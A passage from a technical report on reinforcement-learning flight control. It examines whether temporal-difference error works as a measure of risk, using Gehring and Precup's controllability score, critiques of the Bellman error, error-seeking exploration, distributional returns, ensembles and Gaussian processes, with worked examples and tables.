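With α at 0.1, this is about 1.5 points. The average absolute error on the step into the cell is then roughly 1 point, which gives a penalty of about 0.5 at ω = 0.5. Going around the cell takes two extra steps and loses 2 points. The penalty could therefore determine which of two equally short routes the agent takes, but it is too small to make a detour worthwhile. With α at 0.01, it falls to about 0.15.

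The warning thus comes from imperfect learning and fades as the estimates improve. Standard convergence results for Q require α to shrink towards zero, in which case the warning would disappear. This does not contradict the grid results, since the agent learned with persistent noise and often had several equally short routes. But Gehring and Precup measured rewards and value estimates, not visits to the patches, so the experiment does not show how long a detour the agent would take to avoid one.

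The paper includes a second version of the score that handles this problem better. It adds the score of the next action to the target:

C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′(C(s, a) + |δ| − γ₂C(s′, a′))

The new discount factor γ₂ sets how much of the next score to pass back. When the estimates settle, an action's score is γ₂ times the score of the action that follows, minus its own expected absolute error, so it reflects all the errors further along the path. Suppose the policy's route crosses one slippery cell. With settled values, γ₂ at 0.9 and ω at 0.5, the scores would be:

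| Action | One-step score | Look-ahead score | Look-ahead penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the slippery cell | −5.5 | −5.5 | 2.75 |
| Entering the slippery cell | 0 | −4.95 | 2.48 |
| The step before entering | 0 | −4.46 | 2.23 |
| Nine steps before entering | 0 | −1.92 | 0.96 |

Entering the cell now carries a penalty of 2.48 points, enough to justify the two-step detour. The penalty remains after the value estimates stop fluctuating, because it comes from randomness in the reward.

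In flight, consequences often arrive many steps after the action that caused them, so the choice of γ₂ matters. At 50 decisions a second, a γ₂ of 0.9 would leave about half a percent of the warning after one second. With a γ₂ of 0.99, the warning would last longer but still almost disappear within ten seconds.

Adding up absolute errors also exaggerates the risk of a long, noisy route. With no discount, crossing two slippery cells gives a score of −11, but the total reward differs from its average by only about 7.3 points, because a good result in one cell often offsets a bad one in the other. Squared errors do not have this problem. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) shows that a learner can estimate the variance of its total reward with an ordinary TD update. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference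 Learning* (2020) explains that the learner treats the squared TD error as the reward and squares the discount. In the grid, each slippery cell on the route would add about 40 to the variance. This method needs accurate value estimates, but it provides a measure similar to the look-ahead score with an exact meaning, the variance of the total reward.

### Two routes that look alike

Gehring and Precup introduced the look-ahead score for their second experiment, in which the agent had to reach a goal by one of two equally long routes and lost one point per step. Many positions on the routes looked identical to the agent, but one route contained a position that looked different from all the others.

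Identical-looking positions cause TD errors even when nothing in the environment is random. If a position three steps from the goal looks the same as one five steps away, the agent has to use a single value estimate for both. With a reward of −1 per step, an estimate of −4 is one point too low at the first position and one point too high at the second. A position that looks unique can have its own accurate estimate, so a route through it tends to produce smaller errors. An aircraft without an ice sensor has a similar problem, because its measurements may look the same with and without ice even though its response to the elevator differs.

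When the agent used controllability, it learned sooner to take the more recognisable route. It did so both with and without eligibility traces, which keep a fading record of recent actions so that each new error also corrects earlier estimates. In a separate test with γ₂ set to zero, which turns off the look-ahead, an ω of 0.5 still improved learning, but a very large ω slowed it because the agent explored too little.

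The two routes were equally long, so the agent did not have to travel further to take the recognisable one. The experiment shows that the score can guide a choice between equally good options when information is missing. It does not show whether the agent would accept a longer route to get better information.

### The simulated helicopter

The third experiment is the closest to flight control. The agent had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering over a point while random winds pushed it. The helicopter's state had 12 variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. The agent used four inputs to control the power of the main and tail rotors and the tilt of the main rotor. Gehring and Precup allowed four settings for each input, which gave 256 possible actions.

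At each step the agent lost points in proportion to its distance from the hover point. If it crashed or drifted too far away, the episode ended with a further penalty, which was larger the earlier this happened. Each version of the learner ran 50 times. All versions used the step sizes that worked best without controllability, which gave plain Sarsa an advantage.

Both versions with a positive ω kept the helicopter in the air significantly longer during learning than plain Sarsa. With ω at 50, flight times improved sharply early on, but the agent became too cautious, explored too little and ended with a suboptimal way of flying.

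Gehring and Precup give several reasons why caution helped. A single bad action can cause a crash. It is also hard to tell which action was at fault, since the helicopter may crash long after the real mistake, despite good attempts to recover. A cautious agent also survives longer, so it gets more experience from each episode. It can usually postpone a risky action, because many sequences of actions lead back to the same state.

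At first, the score reflects both the agent's ignorance and the randomness of the wind. As the value estimates improve, the agent's ignorance shrinks and the scores rise. Gehring and Precup argue that the agent therefore begins with stable or familiar states and gradually extends its range. Test pilots expand a flight envelope in a similar way, but they also have limits and recovery plans, which the score does not provide.

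The results are limited evidence about aircraft. The paper reports flight times rather than a count of crashes, and longer flights do not rule out a rare fatal action. The features also treated each of the 12 state variables separately, so for any given action the agent could only add up their effects. It could not learn, for example, that a steep tilt is especially dangerous close to the ground. The agent compared 256 fixed actions, but the X8's elevons move continuously, so its designers would have to divide their range into steps or build the penalty into the training of the policy.

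### How much caution to ask for

The grid shows why a large ω can be harmful. With no discount on the look-ahead score, one slippery cell on the route lowers the score by 5.5ω points. At ω = 0.5, avoiding that cell is worth up to two extra steps. At ω = 50, it is worth 275, more than the 150 steps allowed in an episode, so the agent would wander until time ran out rather than cross one slippery cell. Rewards in the helicopter task had a different scale, so the two weights are not directly comparable. A designer has to choose ω again whenever the rewards change.

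Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, found a similar problem in video games. They extended controllability to options, which are longer courses of action that the agent can choose as a unit, and used the squared TD error. Their weight ψ plays the role of ω. After training, the agents had these average scores over 100 games:

| Weight ψ | MsPacman | Amidar | Q*Bert |
|---|---|---|---|
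| 0 | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

A moderate weight improved the best score in every game, but the best weight varied. In Q\*Bert, raising ψ from 0.10 to 0.15 cut the score by about 90%. Results also varied a lot from game to game, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

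The weight can also change during training, but the two papers suggest opposite schedules. Gehring and Precup propose lowering ω over time if safety is not critical, so that the agent starts cautiously and later moves towards the best policy. Jain and colleagues suggest starting ψ at zero to encourage exploration, then raising it to keep the agent away from unsafe states. Their schedule makes sense in a simulator, where early crashes do no physical damage. On a real aircraft, it would apply the least caution when the policy has had the least training, so Gehring and Precup's order is safer. But even their schedule relies most on the scores early in training, when those scores are based on the least data.

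### Later work

Few later studies use TD error to steer exploration away from risk, and more recent methods tend to use it in the other direction. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2025) rewards large absolute errors, and *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Parker and Sheppard, 2025) favours results that are better than expected. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) lists Gehring and Precup's method among those that encourage exploration towards errors, although the minus sign in their definition means that it discourages such exploration.

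Jain and colleagues made the most direct extension. They changed the training goal, rather than adjusting each choice of action, so that the policy maximises reward while keeping the squared error small for the first state and option of an episode. They tested this on a grid of four rooms in which some cells gave a random reward between −15 and 15, with an average of zero, the same as for ordinary cells. Over 200 trials, the agent's total reward varied less with the error penalty than without it, and the agent visited the random cells less often, even when this meant a longer route.

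The agent in this grid received the random reward when it entered a cell, whereas in Gehring and Precup's grid it received the reward when it left. This matters because an error on entry lets a one-step penalty apply to the action that the agent should avoid. Success in such a grid is weak evidence that the penalty would help with dangers that appear many steps later, as a stall often does.

In *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Shahrooei and Baheri (2025) also placed the random reward on entry. Their agent chooses the action with the highest Q − βU, where U is a risk score and β is its weight. To find U, the method converts the current value estimates for all the actions in a state into one set of probabilities and their update targets into another. It then finds the most efficient way to change the first set into the second. An action gets a high U if its probability accounts for much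 of the change. In their example, with β at 0.5, an action with a Q of 0.4 and a U of 0.62 scores about 0.09, so it loses to one with a Q of 0.3 and a U of 0.37, which scores about 0.11.

Shahrooei and Baheri's clearest success was in a 10 by 7 grid with a cliff along one side and cells that dragged the agent towards it. Average failures fell from about 73 with plain Sarsa to about 22 with the risk score. The paper's text gives this as a 35% reduction, but the counts in its table imply 70%. The benefit disappeared in their hardest task, which used a simulated rover that could not see obstacles reliably. On the largest map, average collisions were identical with and without the risk score. They suggest that the score becomes unreliable when different states look the same.

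They also offer a theorem that a large enough β reduces the share of time spent in risky states. The theorem applies in the long run and does not quantify the reduction. The argument also assumes that actions leading to danger will get high risk scores, which is the main thing a safety case would have to prove.

Some related methods subtract the variance of the total reward from its average. Many of them train a second network to estimate the variance, in some cases with TD updates. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors in this second network can mislead the policy, and replaces it with statistical estimates. One version trains several copies of the value table, each on a random half of the experience, and uses the disagreement between them as the penalty. Another tracks how much the value estimates have fluctuated over training.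 In a simulated superconductor factory, this version reduced the variation in total reward by 63%. The paper's convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay within fixed limits, so it would hold even if the penalty measured risk badly.

A modern flight controller such as the X8's uses neural networks rather than a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) studies two interpretations of the TD error that can disagree once a learner approximates its values. Designers using controllability with a neural network would have to decide which error to average, then check that the resulting score still identifies unpredictable actions.

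## What does a small temporal-difference error prove?

A small TD error shows that two successive value estimates agree with the reward received between them. Both estimates may still be wrong, and the action may still be dangerous. For example, an action that always crashes the aircraft has no TD error once the learner has the right value for it, so it gets a perfect controllability score. The learner avoids it only because its value is low. The score can therefore help only when the value function is already good.

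### Four sources of error

Anything that disturbs the reward or either of the two estimates can add to the TD error. For a pitch controller, the main sources are:

| Source | Example | Does more data remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in rewards and transitions | Gusts move the nose by a different amount each time | No |
| Values not yet learned | The estimate is still 2 points too low | Yes |
| Limits of the function approximator | The network gives a nose-up attitude the same value at high and low airspeed | No, the designer must change the network or its inputs |
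| A changing policy | The controller now responds differently in the next state, so the value of that state has moved | Only once the policy settles |

If each source alone produced errors of 2 points, up or down, all four actions would score −2, but each would call for a different response. The learner should be cautious about the gusts, try the unlearned action more often, and wait for the changing policy to settle. The designer would have to fix the network.

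Keeping the signed average as well would help a little. For squared errors, the split is exact:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

If an estimate is always 2 points too low, its errors have a signed average of 2, while errors caused by gusts average zero. But the network's errors also average zero if its estimate is 2 points too high at one airspeed and 2 points too low at the other, so the signed average would not distinguish this fault from gusts.

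The learner's own random actions also add noise, because Sarsa's target includes the value of whatever action comes next. Suppose 5% of next actions are random and are worth 40 points less than the usual one. The average absolute error is then 3.8 points, even in still air with settled values. This error is a useful warning because it marks states where a random action would be much worse than the usual one, but it disappears when the designer turns the random actions off.

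### Values that are wrong together

An action's expected TD error is called its Bellman error. The value error is the difference between the estimated value and the true value, which is the total reward the policy would collect on average. Designers care about the value error but usually can't measure it, so they often use the Bellman error instead. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the Bellman error is a poor substitute.

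Their argument starts from an equation that links the two errors. If Δ is the value error, then, apart from a change of sign,

Bellman error = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)]

Value errors in the same direction largely cancel in the Bellman error. If γ is 0.99 and every estimate is 100 points too high, the Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. Estimates that are randomly 1 point too high or too low have the same average absolute Bellman error, although they are a hundred times closer to the true values.

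Fujimoto and colleagues show that, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The upper limit is 1 ÷ (1 − γ), so it grows as distant rewards are given more weight. At 50 steps a second, raising γ to 0.999 would keep about 61% of the value of a reward ten seconds away, which would help a controller anticipate a stall, but it would also raise the upper limit to 1,000.

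If every value is wrong by the same amount, the learner still ranks the actions correctly. An error is dangerous when it grows as the aircraft moves towards danger. Suppose the estimates are exact in level flight and become 1 point more optimistic with each step towards a stall. At 50 steps a second, they are 100 points too high after two seconds. With γ at 0.99, the Bellman error never exceeds 1 point during that time, so no single step gives a clear warning. If the aircraft then crashes and the episode ends, the next value is known to be zero, and the full 100-point error appears in the final step.

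Fujimoto and colleagues used five simulated robots to test whether such cancellation happens in practice. Nothing in these simulations was random, so the TD error and the Bellman error were identical. The researchers compared three ways of learning the value of a fixed, expert policy from a million of its own steps. The first minimised the Bellman error. The second moved each estimate towards a target held fixed during the update, much as Sarsa does. The third fitted its estimates to the rewards the policy collected. The first method achieved the smallest Bellman error but typically had the largest value error.

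Another experiment trained each method on a single run of 1,000 steps, so that no relevant step was missing from the data. The ratio of value error to Bellman error came close to both ends of the theoretical range, so the cancellation also occurs outside artificial examples.

### Values the data cannot check

If the Bellman error is zero for every action the policy might take from now on, the values must be correct. But a learner can only check the actions in its data, and when a relevant one is missing, infinitely many wrong values can fit the data exactly.

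The example that Fujimoto and colleagues give has two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The data contain one step, from the first state to the second, but not the action that comes next. If the learner values the recorded action at 99 and the missing one at 100, the TD error is

0 + 0.99 × 100 − 99 = 0

Values of 9.9 and 10 fit equally well, as does any other pair in the same ratio. The TD error can also be large when the action's value is exactly right. If the learner correctly values the recorded action at 0 but values the missing one at −100, the TD error has a magnitude of 99, and a controllability score would penalise the recorded action.

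Soft actor-critic, the method that trained the X8's controller, learns from stored experience. It estimates the value of each next state using an action that its current policy would choose, even if that action has never been tried in that state. A safety pilot can cause a similar problem. If the pilot takes over whenever the angle of attack passes 12°, the data don't include what the learned controller would have done next. The designer can treat each takeover as the end of an episode with a fixed penalty, so that the target no longer depends on an untested estimate.

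In a further experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues trained the value functions on data from increasingly noisy versions of the expert policy. At a noise level of 0.1, for example, 10% of the actions were completely random and the rest were slightly disturbed. The results for the simulated humanoid were:

| Training data | Bellman error, direct minimisation | Value error, direct minimisation | Bellman error, fixed target | Value error, fixed target |
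|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy, no noise | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| Noise level 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| Noise level 0.3 | 0.16 | 70% | 633.68 | 9% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

With direct minimisation, the mean squared Bellman error fell to about a sixteenth of its original size as the noise increased, while the value error, measured as a fraction of the average true value, grew about tenfold. The fixed-target method had far larger Bellman errors but much more accurate value estimates. Direct minimisation can adjust the estimate for an unseen action until the Bellman equation balances, whether or not that estimate is correct.

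Gehring and Precup's learner uses Sarsa and does not minimise the Bellman error directly, so these results don't show that its values are bad. Fujimoto and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the two errors when they examined each learning method separately on the policy's own data. A falling TD error is therefore reasonable evidence that a particular learner is improving at what it regularly does, but it provides little evidence about actions the learner avoids.

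### Untried actions look safe

Gehring and Precup do not give the starting values they used for controllability or for Q. If controllability starts at zero, as is common for such tables, an untried action looks as predictable as one that has given exactly the expected result a thousand times, because the score does not include how often each action has been tried.

The problem is worse when most rewards are negative, as in the grid and helicopter tasks, and Q also starts at zero. Suppose a familiar action has a value of −5 and a score of −2. With ω at 0.5, its total is −6, while an untried action's total is 0, so the learner takes the untried one. Raising ω to 50, which is meant to make the learner more cautious, lowers the familiar action's total to −105 and makes the untried action even more attractive.

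Gehring and Precup argue that the agent begins with familiar states. This makes sense when the alternatives have already produced large errors, but an untried action whose score starts at zero has produced none. They also found that a large ω led to too little exploration, but a few large early errors could have the same effect, so this finding doesn't settle whether the agent begins with familiar states. In the helicopter task, actions also shared features between states, so an action new to one state could get a score from similar states. How well this works depends on whether the states are similar in ways that matter for safety.

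### Avoidance that confirms itself

A designer could instead start every score at a low value, such as −20, so that untried actions look unpredictable. With ω at 0.5, the untried action then comes to −10 and ranks below the familiar one at −6. But an action's score changes only when the learner takes that action, so the low starting value may never be corrected.

Bad early experience can have the same effect. In the earlier example with ω at 0.5, an action worth 10 points with a score of −4 lost to one worth 9 points with a score of −1. Suppose the −4 came entirely from poor value estimates early in training, and the action is now perfectly predictable. Its score would have to rise above −3 for the learner to prefer it. With a step size of 0.01, this would take 29 more tries, but the learner favors the other action until then.

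Random actions could eventually provide those tries, but very slowly. In the helicopter task, the agent had 256 actions and acted randomly 5% of the time, so it would take any given unfavoured action about once in 5,100 visits to the same state. Twenty-nine tries would need about 148,000 visits. With random actions turned off, as on the X8's flights, the score would stay at −4 unless the agent learned about the action from similar states.

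Scores that are too favourable are easier to correct, because the learner takes the action and experiences the errors. In an aircraft, however, the correction may come from an accident. Scores that are too unfavourable usually only reduce performance, but they can affect safety if the avoided action is needed for recovery. For example, pushing the nose down firmly during a stall may produce large errors at first because the controller has little experience of stalls. If the controller avoids this action as a result, it may never learn that the action is correct.

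### Seeking large errors instead

Other researchers treat a large TD error as a sign that there is something to learn. *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues, 2019) presents QXplore, which trains two value functions on a shared pool of experience. The first learns the task in the usual way. The second receives the absolute TD error of the first as its reward, so its policy learns to reach situations that the first predicts badly.

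QXplore reached an average reward of 200 in 4,000 episodes on a simulated running robot that received no reward until it had moved 5 units forward. The best of three earlier methods needed 8,440 episodes, although those methods used a different underlying learning algorithm. In a variant with a penalty for leaving the starting area and a much larger reward further on, QXplore also did far better than a method that seeks unfamiliar states. It crossed the penalised area because the unexpected penalties increased the TD error. A flight controller trained this way would also be drawn to unexpected penalties, including those for losing control.

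Late in training, the exploring policy sometimes stopped just short of the reward line or crossed back and forth over it, because the temporal-difference errors were largest there. If an aircraft's reward dropped sharply at the stall, the same behavior would mean repeatedly flying into and out of the stall, which would be useful in a simulator but very dangerous in the air. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that their method may be unsuitable where failures have real consequences, and they contrast it with Gehring and Precup's safer approach.

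The QXplore paper also considers tasks where the reward is the same everywhere. A perfect value function would have no TD error in such a task, so the error couldn't guide exploration. In practice, neural networks trained to output a constant deviated from it on unfamiliar inputs, and the deviation grew with distance from the training data. QXplore therefore sought unfamiliar states. It was guided by the network's failure to generalise, which a designer can't rely on as a measure of danger.

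Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024), in *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, developed a similar method called Stationary Error-seeking Exploration. The agent seeks the largest single error ahead rather than the largest sum of errors, so it has no incentive to prolong an episode to collect many small ones. After an initial period of random actions, it chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of value and predicted error. In the tuned version, this was equivalent to maximizing Q plus about 0.54 times the predicted error. Gehring and Precup often subtracted 0.5 times the average error, so the two rules give error similar weights with opposite signs, although their rewards were on different scales.

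The method did better than ε-greedy exploration on three simple simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft on the Moon. The standard version of the landing task has random terrain that the lander can't see. Griesbach and D'Eramo replaced this terrain with flat ground, because errors caused by unseen terrain would never disappear and the agent would keep seeking them. They conclude that the method does not yet work in most environments with randomness, which would include flight in turbulence.

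Their 2025 follow-up method, Stable Error-seeking Exploration, handles continuous actions. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* tests it on eight simulated environments, with three kinds of reward in each. Adding it to soft actor-critic made little difference when the reward gave steady guidance, but helped greatly when every action was penalized and only reaching the goal was rewarded. It roughly doubled the computation, and it could still get stuck when rewards were random.

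### Separating ignorance from noise

Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, try to isolate the epistemic part of the error. They train several value functions on different random selections of the same experience, then calculate each function's TD error on the same recorded step and measure the spread. The reward and next state are the same for every function, so randomness in that step doesn't add to the spread, which measures only how much the functions disagree.

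In Gehring and Precup's grid, for example, a step out of a slippery cell might earn −12 instead of the average −1. Four functions with accurate values would each have a TD error of −11, so the absolute error would be large but the spread would be zero. On another step, the four errors might be 2, −2, 1 and −1. Their average size is only 1.5, but their standard deviation is about 1.8, which shows that the functions have not yet learned the values.

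This method benefits from the same cancellation that Fujimoto and colleagues criticise. If all the estimates are too high by b, the bias in the average TD error is only (γ − 1)b, or −1 point when b is 100 and γ is 0.99. Flennerhag and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want to measure uncertainty without being misled by a shared bias. But it is a weakness for a designer who needs to know whether the values are correct, because the spread is small when all the functions make the same mistake.

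The spread can also shrink too early if the functions become too similar. To prevent this, the researchers can add a different fixed, random function to each one. The spread can only be calculated after a step is completed, so it can't be used directly to choose an action. Flennerhag and colleagues instead add it to the reward of a separate exploring policy, which learns to predict where the spread will be high.

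*Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* tested its method on Deep Sea, among other tasks. Deep Sea is a grid in which only one of an enormous number of possible policies finds the reward. In a harder version, moves sometimes went wrong at random and the agent could not recover within the episode. Of the methods compared, only this one was nearly optimal on both versions. It also raised average scores by 30% on a set of hard-to-explore video games, but worsened performance on a simple task of driving a car up a hill. All of these tests rewarded disagreement, so they don't show how well the same measure would work as a penalty.

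### When to seek errors and when to avoid them

Giving the controller a bonus for large temporal-difference (TD) errors makes sense in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, if more data can reduce those errors. The bonus sends the controller to states where its value estimates are inaccurate, including states near the stall. With simulated turbulence, a bonus based on the absolute TD error could keep the controller in the strongest gusts, where it has little left to learn. A designer could begin without turbulence and add it later, or base the bonus on disagreement between value functions instead.

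On a real aircraft, a penalty makes more sense. Gusts and limited knowledge are both reasons to avoid an action the controller can't yet recover from, so it matters less that the score mixes the two. But the penalty doesn't protect against an untried action that starts with a perfect score, and it can keep the controller from collecting the data needed to correct a bad score. The designer therefore needs another way to decide which new actions are safe to try.

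The flight scores could start from those learned in simulation, but they would be only as good as the simulator. The X8's first simulator did not reproduce the oscillation seen in flight, so training in it would probably have produced good scores for the commands that caused the oscillation.

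## Do other measures of uncertainty guide a flight controller better?

A running average of TD errors does not show whether an action is unpredictable because of gusts or because the controller has hardly tried it. The three main alternatives are to estimate the whole range of total rewards that may follow an action, to compare the predictions of several value networks, and to model the aircraft's motion with a method that also gives error bars. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tested the first on a simulated business jet, with good results. But no published study appears to compare any of the three with TD error on the same flight task.

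### The whole range of returns

The return is the total discounted reward that follows an action, and Q(s, a) is its average. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full probability distribution of the return, written Z(s, a). It applies the reasoning behind the TD error to distributions instead of single numbers:

Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′)

Here the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution.

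The Delft controllers represent the distribution by its quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below 10% of the time. To learn it, the network weights each error by 0.9 if the new target lies below the current estimate and by 0.1 if it lies above. The estimate settles where about one target in ten lies below it. The learner compares every current quantile with every target quantile, so with 32 quantiles it calculates 1,024 TD errors per step instead of one.

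The spread of the return includes randomness from later steps. In Gehring and Precup's grid, for example, the step into a slippery cell has a wide spread of returns, so the learner can detect the risk before it enters. The one-step controllability score does not reliably show the risk that early.

Once learning has converged, the spread of the learned distribution mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty, but early in training it also reflects poor estimates. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learned distribution does not by itself separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The network also produces a distribution for an action the learner has never tried, and that distribution is not guaranteed to be wide.

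A distributional value network requires moderately more computation than an ordinary one. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Homola (2024) counted 9,473 parameters in the distributional network and 5,185 in the ordinary one. Training took 16.1 seconds per episode instead of 11.8, partly because the ordinary learner lost control more often, which ended its episodes early. The aircraft would carry only the policy network, which is the same in both methods.

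### Choosing by the worst outcomes

A learner that has the whole distribution of returns can rank actions by something other than the average, commonly conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose a steep pull-up has ten equally likely returns, nine of 20 points and one of −80. A gentle pull-up returns 7 points twice, 8 points six times and 9 points twice. The steep pull-up has the better average, 10 against 8, but its worst two outcomes average (−80 + 20) ÷ 2 = −30, against 7 for the gentle one. A learner that ranks actions by the average of their worst 20% of outcomes would choose the gentle pull-up.

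Another rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With a multiple of 1, the steep pull-up scores 10 − 30 = −20 and the gentle one about 7.4, so this rule makes the same choice. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a spaceflight paper, notes that a learner can calculate both measures from the same quantiles. The two measures differ when the rare outcome is a good one. An action that returns 10 points nine times and 110 once has an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 30, so it scores −10 under the standard-deviation rule, although its worst outcome is 10.

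A third rule, the Wang transform, shifts weight smoothly from the good quantiles to the bad ones. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it alongside CVaR. If returns are normally distributed, the Wang transform gives the mean plus ξ standard deviations, where ξ is negative for a cautious learner.

None of these rules gives much weight to very rare disasters. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 points, the average of its worst 10% of outcomes falls by only about 0.01 points. The estimate also can't include the disaster until the learner has experienced it or something like it. Ranking actions by their worst outcomes helps against failures that happen fairly often in training, but it can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours.

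### Several networks that disagree

*Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* compares the TD errors of several value functions. A designer can also directly compare the predictions of several value networks, called an ensemble. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and differ elsewhere, and *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) treats their disagreement as the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

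If each network predicts a distribution of returns, the law of total variance separates noise from disagreement:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means

The first term is the noise that the networks expect, and the second is their disagreement about the average return. Suppose five networks make these predictions for two actions:

| Network | Familiar action in gusts: mean | Variance | Rarely tried action in calm air: mean | Variance |
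|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 17 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 18 | 16 | 0.6 |
| Average | 10 | 16 | 10 | 0.4 |

For the familiar action, the noise is 16 and the variance of the means is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.4. For the rarely tried action, the noise is 0.4 and the variance of the means is (36 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 36) ÷ 5 = 16. Both actions have an average return of 10 and a total variance of 16.4, so a learner that penalised total variance would treat them alike. In a simulator, only the rarely tried action would be worth exploring further.

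Researchers don't all separate noise from disagreement in the same way. Suppose one network predicts a return of either 8 or 12 and another predicts exactly 10. Their means agree, so the formula gives a noise of 2 and no disagreement. The method that Carrasco-Davis and colleagues build on compares the networks quantile by quantile, giving a noise of 1 and a disagreement of 1. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which concerns power grids, takes its noise from the first method and its disagreement from the second. Here that would give 2 and 1, which add up to more than the total variance of 2. A designer who sets a limit on either quantity needs to know which definition was used.

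Disagreement misses errors that all the networks share, so Carrasco-Davis and colleagues add the squared difference between the average prediction and the learning target. If all five networks predict 10 and the target is 4, this adds 36. But this difference is the TD error of the average prediction, so it brings back some of the noise that the ensemble had separated out.

Soft actor-critic already uses a very small ensemble of two value networks, taking the lower estimate to avoid overestimating values. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them, so the method mildly penalizes disagreement. Two networks give only a crude measure of uncertainty, however, and *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (2025) observes that the estimate fluctuates even with larger ensembles because the networks start from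 random weights.

The computing time an ensemble adds depends on how much its networks share. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues gave one network ten separate output layers and timed it on a video game. Each training iteration took 28.4 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 17.8 without the ensemble, an increase of 60%. On a graphics processor, which does the calculations in parallel, the increase was 12%. Ten fully separate networks, trained one after another, would take about ten times as long as one.

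Designers can also combine an ensemble with CVaR, which focuses on bad outcomes. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), each member predicts a distribution of returns, and the car chooses its action by CVaR. One of the paper's measures of epistemic uncertainty is how much the members' CVaR estimates differ. For an aircraft, this measure would flag actions whose average return is well known but whose worst outcomes are not.

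### A model of the motion with error bars

The third alternative predicts how the aircraft will move rather than how much reward it will collect. A Gaussian process predicts the result of a new action from the results of similar past actions and gives an error bar for each prediction. It is one way to get the statistical model with reliable bounds that Berkenkamp and colleagues assume.

The designer first chooses a kernel, a function k that says how similar two situations are. *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the standard formula for the variance of a prediction at a new point x:

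σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x, X)

Here X is the set of past measurement points, k(x, X) lists how similar the new point x is to each of them, and K contains the similarities among the past points, with measurement noise included. The second term is how much the data reduce the uncertainty.

Suppose engineers have measured an aircraft's pitching moment once, at an angle of attack of 5°. Before the measurement, the variance is 1 everywhere, and the measurement noise has a variance of 0.01. A common bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 2° gives a similarity of about 0.607 between 5° and 7°. The variance at 7° is then 1 − 0.607² ÷ 1.01 ≈ 0.64, so the standard deviation is about 0.8. The standard deviation is only about 0.1 at 5°, but it is still about 1 at 13°, closer to the stall, where the measurement provides almost no information.

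A Gaussian process assigns high variance to an untried action far from the data, whereas a controllability score that starts at zero rates the same action as perfectly predictable. This is the main advantage of a Gaussian process for exploration. The variance is epistemic, and the model treats measurement noise separately, usually with one fixed level for all conditions. But the variance formula uses the positions of the measurements and not their results, so a surprising measurement changes the prediction without widening the error bar unless the engineers also adjust the kernel or the noise level.

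The error bars are also accurate only if the kernel is suitable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a result that the true dynamics lie within the model's confidence intervals with high probability, but only under the paper's assumptions about the dynamics. A kernel that suits cruise may give error bars that are much too narrow near the stall.

Computation is the main practical obstacle. The standard method inverts K, which takes work proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. At 50 measurements a second, one minute of flight provides 3,000 points and ten minutes provide 30,000. That tenfold increase in data takes about 1,000 times the work, and K grows to 900 million entries. *Gradient-Enhanced Partitioned Gaussian Processes for Real-Time Quadrotor Dynamics Modeling* (2026) calls this scaling a major limitation. The designer also needs a separate Gaussian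 process for each predicted quantity, which means six for the quadrotor in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*.

Each prediction covers only one short step. To judge where an action will lead five seconds later, a controller running at 50 steps a second would have to chain 250 predictions, and the uncertainty usually grows along the way. A value network estimates the long-term result in a single calculation, although that estimate may be wrong.

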